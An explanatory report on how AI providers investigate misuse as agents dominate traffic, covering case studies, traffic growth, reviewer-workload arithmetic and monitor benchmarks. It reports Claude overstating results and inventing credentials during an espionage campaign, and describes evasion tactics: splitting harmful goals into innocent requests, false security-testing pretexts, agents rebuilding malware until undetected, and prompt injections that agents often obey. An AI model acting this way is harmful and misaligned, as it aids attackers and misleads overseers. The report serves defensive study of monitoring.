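# Human investigation of AI misuse when agents generate most of the traffic

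## What misuse investigators do and what agents change

AI misuse investigators establish what someone did with an AI model, who that person was and what should be done about it. Model providers employ investigators, including a Threat Intelligence team at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and others at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They involved hacking, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons and distillation (training another model on Claude's outputs).

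Until recently, misuse investigators mostly read conversations in which a person typed requests and a chatbot answered. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's team, describes how that changed during 2025. In March, attackers were writing malware and phishing messages by copying and pasting from chatbots. Once Anthropic released Claude Code, a tool that writes and runs software by itself, they used it to produce code faster. By September, Klein's team was investigating a hacking campaign in which the model did most of the work and people mainly supervised.

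### Agents, runs, accounts and actors

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop and takes actions through tools, with little or no human input between steps. The tools let it run code, log in to a server or send messages to other agents. A run is one agent's work on one task from start to finish, and a transcript is the written record of a run. An account is the customer record that a provider can bill, suspend or ban, and many agents may run under one account. The actor is the person or group directing the activity, who may use many accounts, including other people's.

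A monitor is software that reads activity and scores how likely it is to be harmful, so that people know where to look. Scoring is hard because an actor can split a harmful goal into small requests and mix innocent ones among them. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) includes this tactic among its test cases.

An investigator wants to know about a run and an actor, but the provider has records of requests and accounts, which do not match runs and actors neatly. Customers' own software calls Anthropic's models through its public API, and *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the company has no reliable way to group these separate requests into sessions. It can follow a session from beginning to end in Claude Code, its own product. For API traffic, an investigator often has to piece the run together.

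### One case in six steps

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page divides the work into six steps: detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, strengthen and share. A Russian espionage case from the September 2026 report illustrates them. Anthropic calls the actor GTG-20006. GTG stands for "Generative Threat Group", Anthropic's name for actors who abuse AI.

GTG-20006 targeted ministries, defence bodies, embassies, think tanks and drone manufacturers, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Agents ran most of the operation. They registered internet domains, sent phishing emails, watched for victims who fell for them and sorted hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. They also checked whether security products had begun to detect the actor's malware and, if so, altered and rebuilt it until those products no longer detected it. People chose the targets and reviewed what came back. Anthropic found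 that the human operator otherwise stepped in mainly to adjust the stored instructions that drove the workflows.

Investigations begin with leads, which Anthropic gets from its detection tools, enforcement staff, intelligence partners and public sources. The September report does not identify the first signal in the GTG-20006 case. Detection is better documented in an earlier case, GTG-1002, a Chinese state-sponsored campaign against roughly 30 organisations. Its operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences, and they broke the attack into tasks that looked routine individually. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) says that the sustained nature of the attack eventually exposed it. At this stage, people judge which leads deserve a case and how far to follow them. OpenAI's *Disrupting a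 new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes how investigators started with some AI-generated social media posts and found a much larger operation around a supposed Israeli think tank, whose website carried misattributed academic work and an index favourable to Russia.

The investigators then reconstruct what the actor did. For GTG-20006, they identified more than 20 targeted organisations, a count that includes planning and reconnaissance as well as live attacks. An organisation can be targeted without losing anything, so investigators have to work out which ones were harmed. Agents make this harder because their reports of their own work can be wrong. In the GTG-1002 campaign, Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented data, such as credentials that did not work. A transcript that records a successful break-in is therefore weak evidence that one happened.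 Anthropic's investigators validated only a handful of intrusions in that campaign.

Human boasting creates a similar problem. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a romance scam whose operators appeared, from what they typed into ChatGPT, to be taking thousands of dollars a day. The investigators could not verify the figure. They had more success checking a set of fake law firms. They found no evidence of bar licences in public sources, and the firms' street addresses did not appear to exist.

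Anthropic hedges most on attribution. It says its view of GTG-20006 is consistent with public reporting that links the actor to Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group that the US and UK governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR. One operator speaks Russian, and the choice of victims fits Russian state espionage. Microsoft (2026) had already examined part of the same activity, in which the attackers tampered with hotel Wi-Fi to reach travellers' devices. On 31 July it attributed those attacks to a sub-cluster of Midnight Blizzard, citing similar victims and technical overlaps with the group's earlier operations. The two findings support each other, but less strongly than independent findings would, because Microsoft credits Anthropic and OpenAI with helping and Anthropic relies on public reporting.

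Much of the evidence for attribution comes from traces that people leave. Klein described several to CyberScoop in the case of GTG-1002. Its infrastructure overlapped with that of earlier Chinese state groups, and it chose targets that China's Ministry of State Security would plausibly want. The operators mostly kept office hours, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday. Technical skill used to be another trace, but Anthropic now considers it unreliable, since a lone activist with stolen keys can sustain a campaign that until recently would have needed a skilled team. Working hours may also become unreliable as agents keep working overnight. People still choose the targets in the cases that Anthropic describes, so attribution will probably have to rely more on that choice.

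To disrupt an operation, Anthropic bans the accounts involved, but choosing when to do so is hard. A quick ban limits the damage but warns the actor, who may have other undiscovered accounts. Over the ten days it took to map GTG-1002, Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them instead of waiting for the full picture. A ban also only cuts off access to the provider's own model. It does not remove malware from a victim's laptop or stop an actor who has other means. One ChatGPT user with links to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning an influence operation against Japan's prime minister. The model refused, but the user's later status reports suggested to OpenAI that the operation had gone ahead anyway.

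Next, investigators use closed cases to improve defences. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) reviewed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators had both helped find them. The team summarised each account's activity, matched it to a standard catalogue of attack techniques and scored its risk from 0 to 100. Neither technical skill nor the number of techniques predicted the score well. GTG-1002 scored the maximum of 100 with 30 techniques, while several low-risk actors used more. It stood out because its operators had chained the steps together so that agents could carry them out unaided. Anthropic has since updated its classifiers (the models that flag prohibited requests) and begun developing signals for this kind of chaining.

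The last step, sharing, has drawn the most outside criticism. When Anthropic published the GTG-1002 case, security researcher Kevin Beaumont objected that the report contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that help other defenders recognise an intrusion. Klein told CyberScoop that the company had given them privately to organisations it has sharing agreements with. In its public report on GTG-20006, Anthropic named the malware families and included indicators.

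### From chat log to agent transcript

Investigators can fairly easily infer a user's intent from a chat log, because much of it is in the user's own words. Most cases in OpenAI's February 2026 report are of this kind. Scammers pasted in messages for translation, and at least one gave "scammer" as an occupation when asking for tax advice.

An agent's transcript contains much less from the person and much more from the machine. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, nearly all presumably innocent. In a typical session the user writes only about four prompts. Each prompt leads to around 10 actions on average, and sometimes more than 100, with about 2,400 words of output. Multiplied out, that is some 40 actions and nearly 10,000 words per session. The user makes most of the decisions about what to do, but only about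 a fifth of those about how to do it. An investigator looking for intent may have only four short prompts to read, and has to infer the rest from commands and files. The sample excludes sessions that run with no user present, which may contain even less human writing.

Agents also change how fast the work goes and how long it runs without interruption. Anthropic's figures from early 2026 put the median stretch of uninterrupted work in Claude Code at about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in about three months. Attackers use agents more intensively than ordinary users do. GTG-1002's agents made several requests per second at their peak. In one sequence Anthropic describes, agents spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack.

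Agents also work in parallel. The September 2026 report describes another group, Chinese-speaking operators whom Anthropic calls GTG-10007, whose lead agent divided the work among many others running at once. Saved notes on targets and stolen credentials let later sessions continue where earlier ones had stopped. No single transcript shows all of such an operation, and the transcripts may be spread across several companies. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, cite a breach of Mexican government bodies and water utilities in which the attackers used both OpenAI's models and Claude. They argue that if attackers keep spreading their steps across vendors, no single observer will have enough data to detect an attack robustly.

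### Five tests of a meaningful investigation

A provider could keep a full staff of investigators whose work makes little difference. Their effect depends on coverage, correctness, timeliness, authority and improvement.

Coverage means that people examine enough of the activity to have a fair idea of what they are missing, which they cannot get by reading only what monitors flag. The 832 accounts that Guru and colleagues studied are informative about actors whom Anthropic caught and could describe in detail, but they give no measure of those who escaped. A provider that cannot group API requests into runs also cannot easily work out what share of runs its staff have looked at.

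Investigators also have to be correct about what happened and who was responsible, and outsiders can seldom check their findings. Klein told CyberScoop that he could not disclose all the evidence pointing to China in the GTG-1002 case. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use a closely watched American model when they could build their own, and suspected that they wanted to be seen. Her doubt does not disprove the attribution, but the public report gives readers little evidence to resolve it.

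Investigating an attack can take much longer than carrying one out. Investigators took ten days to map GTG-1002. In another case, Anthropic found that suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters went from one stolen token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Investigators can act before they finish, as the bans during those ten days show. But an investigation that begins after a three-hour theft can only limit what the attacker does next.

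Authority is the power to change the outcome by widening a case, banning an account or reversing a ban that software imposed. A person who just approves the software's recommendations has only formal authority. GTG-1002's agents waited for their operators' approval before moving from reconnaissance to attack, so the operators did make the decision, but they made it after a few minutes with a summary of several hours' work. An investigator who signs off on a machine-written case file is in much the same position, and the authority is of little use without time to question what the file contains.

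Finally, improvement means using each case to strengthen the defences. GTG-20006 makes this harder, because updating a security product to detect one version of the group's malware helps very little if agents can rebuild the malware straight away. But the rebuilding follows a pattern of its own, in which agents test malware against security products, change it and test again. Antivirus companies mainly see the finished files, while the provider whose model does the rebuilding can see the process. A safeguard that detects this process should stay useful for longer than one that detects a particular file.

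## How fast agent traffic is growing and how little of it people can read

The share of agent activity that investigators can cover depends on the total amount. The most useful figure would be the number of runs agents complete each day, but the best public figures are for other things, such as users, requests to websites and tokens (the short pieces of text, often a word or part of one, that a model reads and writes).

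### Agents and people on OpenRouter

The most detailed figures come from OpenRouter, a company that passes developers' requests to models from dozens of labs. Its *State of AI, 2026* (2026) covers 3.13 quadrillion tokens and 209 billion requests between December 2025 and November 2026. Weekly traffic grew from 5.4 trillion to 250 trillion tokens over that period, doubling about every nine weeks on average. The final week averaged about 36 trillion tokens a day, compared with about 8.6 trillion a day for OpenAI's entire API in October 2025, according to *State of AI* (Aubakirova and Midha, 2025).

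OpenRouter separates agents from people by looking at API keys, the credentials that customers' software uses to send requests. Each month it scores every key from 0 to 1 on seven signals, including how often the key is used to call tools and how quickly its requests follow one another. Keys that score 0.5 or more count as agentic, those below 0.25 as human and the rest as mixed. The label describes how a key is used, so a person may be closely supervising the agent that uses an agentic key.

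By this measure, the agents' share of tokens rose from 19% in December 2025 to 79% in November 2026. In August, PPC Land (2026) reported that agents were using nearly five times as many tokens as people, after growing roughly fourteenfold since February. By late November, they were using 8.3 times as many.

Some accounts of the August figures contain mistakes. Renascence's *AI Agents Overtake Humans as Top Token Users on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that agents overtook people on 6 February 2025, which would spread the fourteenfold growth over eighteen months. OpenRouter gives the date as 6 February 2026. The earlier year is also implausible because EconoTimes' *Agentic-Labeled Keys Accounted for 76% of OpenRouter's October Token Volume* (2026) puts agentic keys at only 8% of tokens in October 2025. *Agent Token Usage Surpasses Humans, OpenAI Releases In-House Chip Benchmarks* (2026) gives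 the agents' 7.3 trillion tokens in August as a weekly total. It must be a daily average, since Asplund's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* (2026) estimates that the whole platform handled about 250 trillion tokens a month that summer, or roughly eight trillion a day.

Whether agents generate "most" of the traffic depends on the unit. In November, agentic keys accounted for 79% of tokens and 54% of spending, but only 21% of requests. Their share of conversations is probably smaller still, because agentic conversations averaged 112 turns in October and human ones averaged six. Someone who picked conversations at random would probably draw mostly human ones, though the agentic ones would take far longer to read.

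OpenRouter is also a small and unusual part of the market. Its chief operating officer, Chris Clark, estimated its share of the world's AI usage at roughly 1% when it was handling 28 trillion tokens a week, according to SaaStr's *Agents just passed humans in token usage*. By late November, models with downloadable weights handled 78% of its tokens, so its growth is weak evidence about traffic to Claude or ChatGPT. Some of OpenRouter's growth may also come from customers moving existing work to the platform.

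### Why most agent tokens are not new text

A model does not remember earlier steps, so at each step the agent resends the model its instructions, the files it has read and the results of every previous action. Providers cache this repeated text and charge less for it, but it still counts towards the token total.

Suppose that each step adds c tokens and that the software never trims the history. After n steps the transcript contains cn tokens of text, but the model has processed far more:

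c × (1 + 2 + … + n) = cn(n + 1)/2

If an agent's run had 112 steps of 1,000 tokens each, an investigator would have 112,000 tokens to read, while the provider would have counted about 6.3 million. Doubling the length of a run doubles the text to read but roughly quadruples the provider's count.

Published estimates of the repeated share range from about 70% to more than 85%. OpenRouter's *Cache is Crucial* (2026) supports the higher figure, reporting that cached text rose from about 60% of agentic tokens in January to just under 90% in September, when the model's output was around 1%. The 70% figure may be a share of all tokens, not just agentic ones. If agents used about 80% of all tokens and 87% of theirs came from the cache, their cached text would be about 70% of all tokens on the platform.

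If uncached text fell from about 40% of agentic tokens to about 15% while the total grew fourteenfold, then uncached text grew only about fivefold. New text probably grew more than that, because much of the uncached text in January was probably old text that the cache had missed. Providers then became much better at caching, with the median provider on OpenRouter caching 44% of agents' input in January and 85% in September. Unless new text became a larger share of the total, it grew between fivefold and fourteenfold.

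Even the small part of agent traffic that is new is too much for people to read. Willison (2026) reports that parallel agents used 72 billion cached tokens, 5.9 billion uncached input tokens and 690 million output tokens to rewrite Bun, a widely used programming tool, in another language. Output was less than 1% of the total, but at three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, one person would need about 17 working years to read it. On the same assumptions, and with output at 1% of agentic tokens, reading what OpenRouter's agents wrote in the last full week of November would have taken about 2.5 million people a full working week.

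### Google, Codex and the open web

Google's token totals are large but don't separate agent traffic from other use. *Jevons or Bust*, a piece from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), reports that Google processed 480 trillion tokens a month in May 2025, fifty times as many as a year earlier, and 1.3 quadrillion a month later that year. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) gives a newer figure for Google's API alone, which processed nearly 32 billion tokens a minute in the third quarter of 2026, or about 1.4 quadrillion a month, up 40% in three months. If that pace continued, API traffic would double about every six months, which is still exponential growth but much slower than fiftyfold a year.

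*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) compares ChatGPT with Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other office work. It counts only output tokens, to avoid counting repeated input. In June 2026, Codex produced 63.3% of the two products' combined output for users at organisations and 16.5% for individual users, although only 17.3% of the organisations' users and fewer than 1% of the individuals had used it in the previous four weeks. The split between chatbot and agent is imperfect, since 21.9% of ChatGPT turns involved a tool and only 60.3% of Codex turns did.

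The number of weekly Codex users grew more than fivefold between January and June, but five months of data is too little to show whether growth will stay exponential or level off as adoption matures. Two other changes matter more for reviewers. More than 10% of users ran at least three agents at once at some point each week. The share of individual users who had handed over at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold, and Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) puts that share at about a quarter. The task lengths are approximate because a model estimated them, but they suggest that runs are getting longer as well as more numerous.

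Figures for the open web are the least useful here. *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the internet company Cloudflare found that bots made 57.5% of webpage requests in June 2026. The technology company Thales put the bots' share at 53% and said they overtook people in 2023. Both figures cover many kinds of bots. Even within AI-driven traffic, the security firm HUMAN Security found that 67.5% came from crawlers that collect training data. It also found that traffic from agents that click links and fill in forms had grown 7,851% in a year, or about eightyfold. Bots may well make most web requests, but these figures do not show that agents do, and one year's growth does not establish an exponential trend. The figures also count visits to websites, whereas a model provider's investigators work from requests to models.

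### How rare misuse fills the queue with false alarms

People cannot read all the traffic, so providers use monitors to choose what people review. Even a monitor that seems accurate can produce mostly false alarms when misuse is rare.

Suppose a provider handles ten million agent runs a day and 1 in 100,000 is harmful (the base rate), for a total of 100 harmful runs. A monitor that flags 90% of harmful runs (its recall) catches 90 and misses ten. If it also flags 0.1% of harmless runs (its false positive rate), it produces about 10,000 false alarms. Only about 0.9% of the roughly 10,090 flagged runs are therefore harmful (the monitor's precision).

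Reviewing every flag at 15 minutes per case would take about 2,500 hours a day, which is eight hours of work for about 315 people, seven days a week. They would review about 0.1% of all runs, and more than 99% of the cases they opened would be innocent.

These numbers are invented, but the relation between them is general. Let N be the number of runs a day, b the base rate, r the recall, f the false positive rate and t the hours needed for each case. Then:

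- Flagged runs per day = N × [br + (1 − b)f]
- Precision = br / [br + (1 − b)f]
- Review hours per day = t × flagged runs per day

If traffic doubles and nothing else changes, reviewers see twice as many of both true and false alarms, so precision stays the same.

When misuse is this rare, the false positive rate matters much more than recall. Raising recall from 90% to 100% would catch the ten missed runs but lift precision only to about 1%. Cutting the false positive rate tenfold would raise precision to about 8% and reduce the daily work to about 270 hours. But cutting the false positive rate tends to lower recall, because a provider can reduce false alarms by raising the score at which the monitor flags a run, and the monitor then misses more harmful runs.

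The base rate of harmful runs matters just as much, but it is harder to know because flagged runs leave out the harmful ones the monitor missed. If 1 run in 1,000 were harmful, the same monitor would have a precision of about 47%, compared with about 0.09% if 1 in a million were.

### What fixed staffing requires of the monitor

Suppose the number of runs doubles every six months while the number of reviewers stays the same. Google's API traffic is growing at about that rate, and OpenRouter's token count and the number of Codex users are growing faster. But Google measures traffic in tokens, and the number of runs may grow more slowly if each run is getting longer.

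| Months from start | Runs per day | False alarms per day at 0.1% | Review hours per day | False positive rate that keeps false alarms at 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 million | 10,000 | 2,500 | 0.1% |
| 6 | 20 million | 20,000 | 5,000 | 0.05% |
| 12 | 40 million | 40,000 | 10,000 | 0.025% |
| 18 | 80 million | 80,000 | 20,000 | 0.0125% |
| 24 | 160 million | 160,000 | 40,000 | 0.00625% |

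After two years the false positive rate has to be one-sixteenth of what it was just to keep the number of false alarms steady. Hiring helps in direct proportion. If the provider doubled its staff over the two years, an eightfold improvement would be enough. In general, if traffic doubles every d months and staff numbers grow by a factor of g, the tolerable false positive rate after T months is approximately:

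f(T) = f(0) × g × 2^(−T/d)

This slightly understates the problem because the number of true alarms grows too. Let C be the review budget, the number of cases that people can examine properly in a day. To fit every flag into the budget, the false positive rate can be no higher than about:

f = C/N − br

With a budget of 10,090 cases a day, the false-alarm rate after two years can be no higher than about 0.0054%, so it has to fall 18.5-fold. Reviewers also need time for the 1,440 harmful runs the monitor flags each day by then. If the growth continued for about three years and five months in total, true alarms alone would fill the budget, and after that even a monitor with no false alarms would flag more cases than the same staff could review.

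If the monitor does not improve and staffing stays fixed, reviewers can read only about one in sixteen flags after two years. If they choose flags at random, they still find 90 harmful runs a day, as they did at the start, but there are now 1,600 a day, so the share they find has fallen from 90% to under 6%. A provider that counted only the cases it closed would not notice the decline. Reading the highest-scored flags first would work better than choosing at random, as long as the most harmful runs get the highest scores.

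Reviewers can also save time by handling related flags together. A security company that tests its clients' defences might set off a monitor hundreds of times a day, and one person could clear them all in a single case. If a case covers k flags on average, the number of cases falls by a factor of k. Grouping works best for honest customers who keep their activity in one account. If an actor spreads runs over many accounts, investigators have to connect the accounts before they can group the flags.

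### What changes when runs get longer

Longer runs create extra work because reviewers have more to read in each case and the monitor has more chances to make a mistake.

Suppose that a monitor checks every action separately and wrongly flags a fraction q of harmless ones. If its mistakes are independent, the chance that it flags a harmless run of n actions is:

f = 1 − (1 − q)^n

When q is very small, this is close to nq. If reviewers need s hours for each action and read the whole run, a case takes ns hours. The total time they spend on false alarms each day is then approximately:

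N × nq × ns = Nqsn²

Doubling the length of runs therefore quadruples the work. Token counts also grow with roughly the square of run length because they include repeated context, so they may be a fairly good guide to this kind of review work, even though they are a poor measure of new text.

If each run starts out at 40 actions, a false positive rate of 0.1% per run means one false alarm in about 40,000 actions, and a 15-minute review allows about 22 seconds per action. Suppose runs grow to 160 actions over the same two years in which their number grows sixteenfold. If the false alarm rate and review time per action stay the same, false alarms would take about 640,000 hours a day to review instead of 2,500, or 256 times as long. To bring the total back to 2,500 hours, the monitor could raise only one false alarm in about ten million actions. Even then, reviewers would have no time left for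 the true alarms, which would need another 1,440 hours a day.

A provider can avoid part of this increase. If the monitor scores each run once as a whole, and its false positive rate does not rise for longer runs, the work grows 64-fold instead of 256-fold. If reviewers also read only a fixed amount of text around the suspicious part, the work grows 16-fold. But reading less makes some attacks easier to miss. A reviewer who saw only a few of the routine-looking tasks in the GTG-1002 campaign could reasonably have cleared them.

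## How automated monitors decide which runs reach a person

Providers screen traffic in layers to reduce the queue to a size that people can handle. A check that uses little compute covers everything, a model that uses more compute reads what the check selects, and people read what remains. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces this approach to a 2001 method for detecting objects in images, in which a fast first layer rejected the vast majority of candidates so that slower layers only had to process the ambiguous ones.

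### From all traffic to a short queue

Anthropic has published figures for a layered system that screens for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) explains that the system's low-compute layer is a probe, a small classifier that reads activations. Activations are the internal numbers a model computes as it processes text. The model computes them anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. For one open model, the paper estimates that a probe takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while even a small separate language model would take about 8 billion.

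Anthropic tried the system on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, built from a smaller Claude model. The system then combined the two scores and marked 0.05% of queries for refusal. A flag from the probe only triggers a check by the classifier, so the probe can raise many false alarms without inconveniencing many users. The two layers also tend to make different mistakes, so their combined score is more accurate than either score alone.

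The invented provider from the previous section can illustrate how layering changes the queue. It has ten million runs a day, of which 100 are harmful. Suppose the cheap check flags 95% of harmful runs and 5% of harmless ones. The more expensive model then flags 95% of the harmful runs it receives and 2% of the harmless ones.

| Stage | Harmless runs left | Harmful runs left |
|---|---|---|
| All traffic | 9,999,900 | 100 |
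| After the cheap check | about 500,000 | 95 |
| After the costlier model | about 10,000 | 90 |

Together the two layers perform like the single monitor in the earlier example, but the expensive model reads only one run in twenty. In general, if r₁ and f₁ are the recall and false positive rate of the cheap check, and r₂ and f₂ are those of the costlier model on the runs it receives:

- Overall recall = r₁ × r₂
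- Overall false positive rate = f₁ × f₂

Each layer removes false alarms but also loses some harmful runs, and later layers cannot recover a run that the first check cleared. The provider has to measure f₂, the second model's false-positive rate, on runs that the first check flagged. These look more suspicious than average, so a model that wrongly flags 2% of ordinary runs will probably wrongly flag a larger share of them.

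Some systems escalate the cases they are least certain about rather than the most suspicious ones. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) describes a pipeline in which each stage passes on only the prompts close to its decision boundary and blocks or allows the rest. Passing on a narrower range of prompts reduces computation but misses more harmful ones. This design suits automatic blocking better than investigation, because the clearest cases of misuse never reach the later stages. To investigate those cases, a provider would have to collect the blocked prompts separately.

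Anthropic's 0.05% flag rate is per query, and an agent's run can contain many queries. If each run made 100 queries and each query were flagged independently, the same system would flag about 5% of runs. Flags probably cluster within runs, which would lower that share, but a low rate per query can still produce a long queue of runs to review.

### What a monitor sees, when it scores and what it judges

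*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, from the University of Oxford, defines a monitor by its view, its cadence and its scoring function.

The view is the part of the run that the monitor is given. It might be the agent's latest message, the whole transcript so far, or a few quotations that another model has picked out. The Oxford monitors read only text, whereas a probe uses activations.

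Cadence is how often the monitor gives a score, which could be at every token, every message or once per run. It limits how early a flag can come, since a monitor that scores only finished runs flags them too late for anyone to stop them. It also affects how much compute the monitor uses. If a monitor rereads the whole transcript at each message, the text it processes grows with roughly the square of the run's length, just as the agent's own token count does.

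The scoring function converts the monitor's input into a number. Most of the Oxford monitors are language models that write a few sentences of reasoning and then rate the run from 1 to 10. More reasoning did not reliably improve accuracy. The researchers tested four prompts with and without a request to think step by step. The request made the output of Google's Gemma 4 49 to 80 times as long and improved its accuracy slightly, while it made the output of Alibaba's Qwen3.6 38 to 113 times as long and reduced its accuracy slightly.

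### How the review budget sets the threshold

A monitor flags a run when any of the run's scores reaches a threshold, which the provider can set to fit its review budget. In the earlier example, the budget allowed about one flag per 1,000 runs. The provider takes the highest score from each of many recent runs and sets the threshold at the value that only one run in 1,000 reaches. Harmful runs can stay in this sample because they are too rare to change the threshold much.

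A threshold can limit how many runs are flagged only if the scores are fine-grained enough. If a monitor gives its top score to 2% of harmless runs, any threshold that flags runs at all will flag at least about 200,000 a day. The provider would then have to choose among the tied runs in some other way, or add another layer. The Oxford researchers ran their three main monitors on two kinds of attack, using Gemma 4. In five of the six combinations, no threshold kept the false positive rate within 2%.

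A threshold that fits the budget on one set of runs may not fit it on another. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, report on a probe built by the AI company Reflection AI. They set it to flag at most 5% of a set of difficult harmless transcripts. At the same threshold, it flagged 5.44% of harmless transcripts in a similar test set but only 0.56% of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions. Reviewers are worse off when a monitor flags more than planned. When the Oxford researchers set one monitor's threshold on a small sample, aiming for a false positive rate of 10%, the actual rate was 13%, which would give a team 30% more false alarms than it expected. Providers therefore need to set thresholds on their own recent traffic and check them often.

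### Judging what the agent does

The Oxford benchmark contains 6,219 transcripts and covers two kinds of attack. Decomposition attacks split a harmful goal into innocent-looking requests. The benchmark has 582 harmful tasks of this kind, typically split into seven requests, and 583 ordinary tasks. Another 582 transcripts mix unrelated harmless requests with the harmful ones.

In a prompt injection attack, a third party plants an instruction in something the agent reads, such as an email. The agent obeyed the instruction in 1,881 of the 2,828 injection transcripts. In the other 947, it ignored the instruction and finished the user's task. The holder of the flagged account is a victim in these cases, so an investigator who treated them as the suspect would be pursuing the wrong person.

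The remaining 1,644 transcripts end with the agent refusing a harmful request. Gemma 4 wrote nearly all of the agents' messages in the benchmark and simulated most of the tool responses.

The researchers tested 17 monitor configurations. Fourteen used general-purpose language models with different prompts, and three used guard models, which are ready-made safety classifiers. The table shows four of the prompted monitors, all running on Gemma 4. AUC is the chance that a monitor scores a random harmful transcript above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Recall is the largest share of harmful transcripts that each monitor caught with a false positive rate of at most 10%.

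| What the monitor reads and judges | Decomposition: AUC | Decomposition: recall | Injection: AUC | Injection: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest message, judging the agent's action | 0.904 | 78.4% | 0.921 | 81.5% |
| Whole transcript, judging the intent of the tasks | 0.960 | 95.6% | 0.521 | No usable threshold |
| Whole transcript, judging the agent's latest action | 0.952 | 94.3% | 0.985 | 99.7% |
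| Extracted quotations, judging how suspicious the agent is | 0.953 | 93.2% | 0.990 | 99.5% |

The two monitors that read the whole transcript detect decomposition attacks almost equally well. On injection attacks, the one that judges the content of the tasks performs close to chance. Every injection transcript contains the planted instruction, whether or not the agent obeys it, and this monitor gave its top score to 63% of the harmless transcripts. The other monitor judges the agent's actions, which show whether it obeyed the instruction. The difference is not specific to Gemma. Across the nine models that ran both monitors on injection attacks, AUC ranged from 0.50 to 0.71 for judging content and from 0.81 to 0.99 for judging actions.

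Guard models had a milder version of the same problem. Meta's Llama Guard 4 fell from an AUC of 0.913 on decomposition attacks to 0.803 on injection attacks, and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard fell from 0.897 to 0.634. They classify text by type of harmful content, and none of their categories covers an agent that follows an instruction its user never gave.

### The harm window

AUC and recall give a monitor credit for flagging a harmful run at any point, even long before anything harmful happens or after the damage is done. The Oxford researchers therefore also measured whether the first flag falls inside the "harm window", which opens when the agent first commits to a harmful action and closes when it carries out the step that achieves the overall goal.

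One of their transcripts shows a phishing attack over 72 messages, numbered from 0. The agent drafts a phishing email at message 14 and commits to sending it at message 25. It collects the passwords that come back, logs in to the company's staff portal and gathers financial data. It commits to sending the data to the attacker at message 67 and sends it at message 68. The harm window runs from message 25 to message 68. A flag at message 14 counts as early, because an unsent draft does no harm, and a flag at message 71 counts as late.

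For decomposition attacks, the monitors usually raised their first flag before the window opened. These figures are again for Gemma 4, with each threshold set in advance on a separate sample of harmless transcripts:

| What the monitor reads and judges | First flag before the window | Inside | After | Never flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest message, judging the agent's action | 44% | 33% | 1% | 22% |
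| Whole transcript, judging the intent of the tasks | 89% | 4% | 1% | 6% |
| Whole transcript, judging the agent's latest action | 74% | 21% | 1% | 4% |
| Extracted quotations, judging how suspicious the agent is | 52% | 38% | 2% | 8% |

Of the four monitors, the content monitor has the highest AUC on these attacks but the worst timing. Choosing the best threshold in hindsight raises the share of its first flags that fall inside the window to 17%, and the extracted-quotation monitor's share to 50%, but a provider has to set the threshold in advance. Timing was much better on injection attacks, where the planted instruction arrives at a definite moment and the agent acts on it at once. On those attacks, the monitor that judges the latest action put 94% of its first flags inside the window, which is usually only two messages long.

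Some of the early flags are more useful than the score suggests. The researchers examined 21 of them and found that 18 fell on preparation, such as drafting a phishing message or looking for someone's credentials. Two fell on steps that were already harmful, and one was a plain mistake. The content monitor also scored poorly partly because it flags the user's request one message before the agent acts on it. The boundaries of the window are uncertain too. A language model chose the opening point for the decomposition attacks, and a model from another company that labelled 40 of the same transcripts chose the same message in 27.

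The effect of an early flag depends on what happens next. If software stops the run, it interrupts someone who has not yet done anything harmful. If an investigator opens the case the next day, the flag has worked, because the investigator can read the rest of the transcript. The problem arises when a reviewer looks straight away, sees only the preparation and reasonably clears the run. The correct flag then achieves nothing unless someone reopens the case.

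People are also unlikely to act within the window, which has a median length of ten messages in decomposition attacks. An agent can usually get through ten messages well before a review ends, unless software pauses the run.

The benchmark's scoring can also differ from an investigator's needs when a transcript ends in a refusal. If the agent refuses at the first harmful step, the benchmark counts a flag as a false positive, because no harm follows. Monitors that judged actions still flagged 28–48% of these transcripts on most models, and the content monitor usually flagged more than 80%, often treating the refusal itself as evidence of bad intent. For an investigator, a refused request can be a good lead. The user whom ChatGPT refused to help against Japan's prime minister, for example, was well worth investigating. But each refused request takes time to review, and that time comes from the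 same budget used to investigate completed attacks.

### What a 10% false positive rate would mean in practice

At ten million runs a day, a 10% false positive rate produces about a million false alarms, a hundred times as many as in the earlier example. Reviewing them all would take about 31,000 people.

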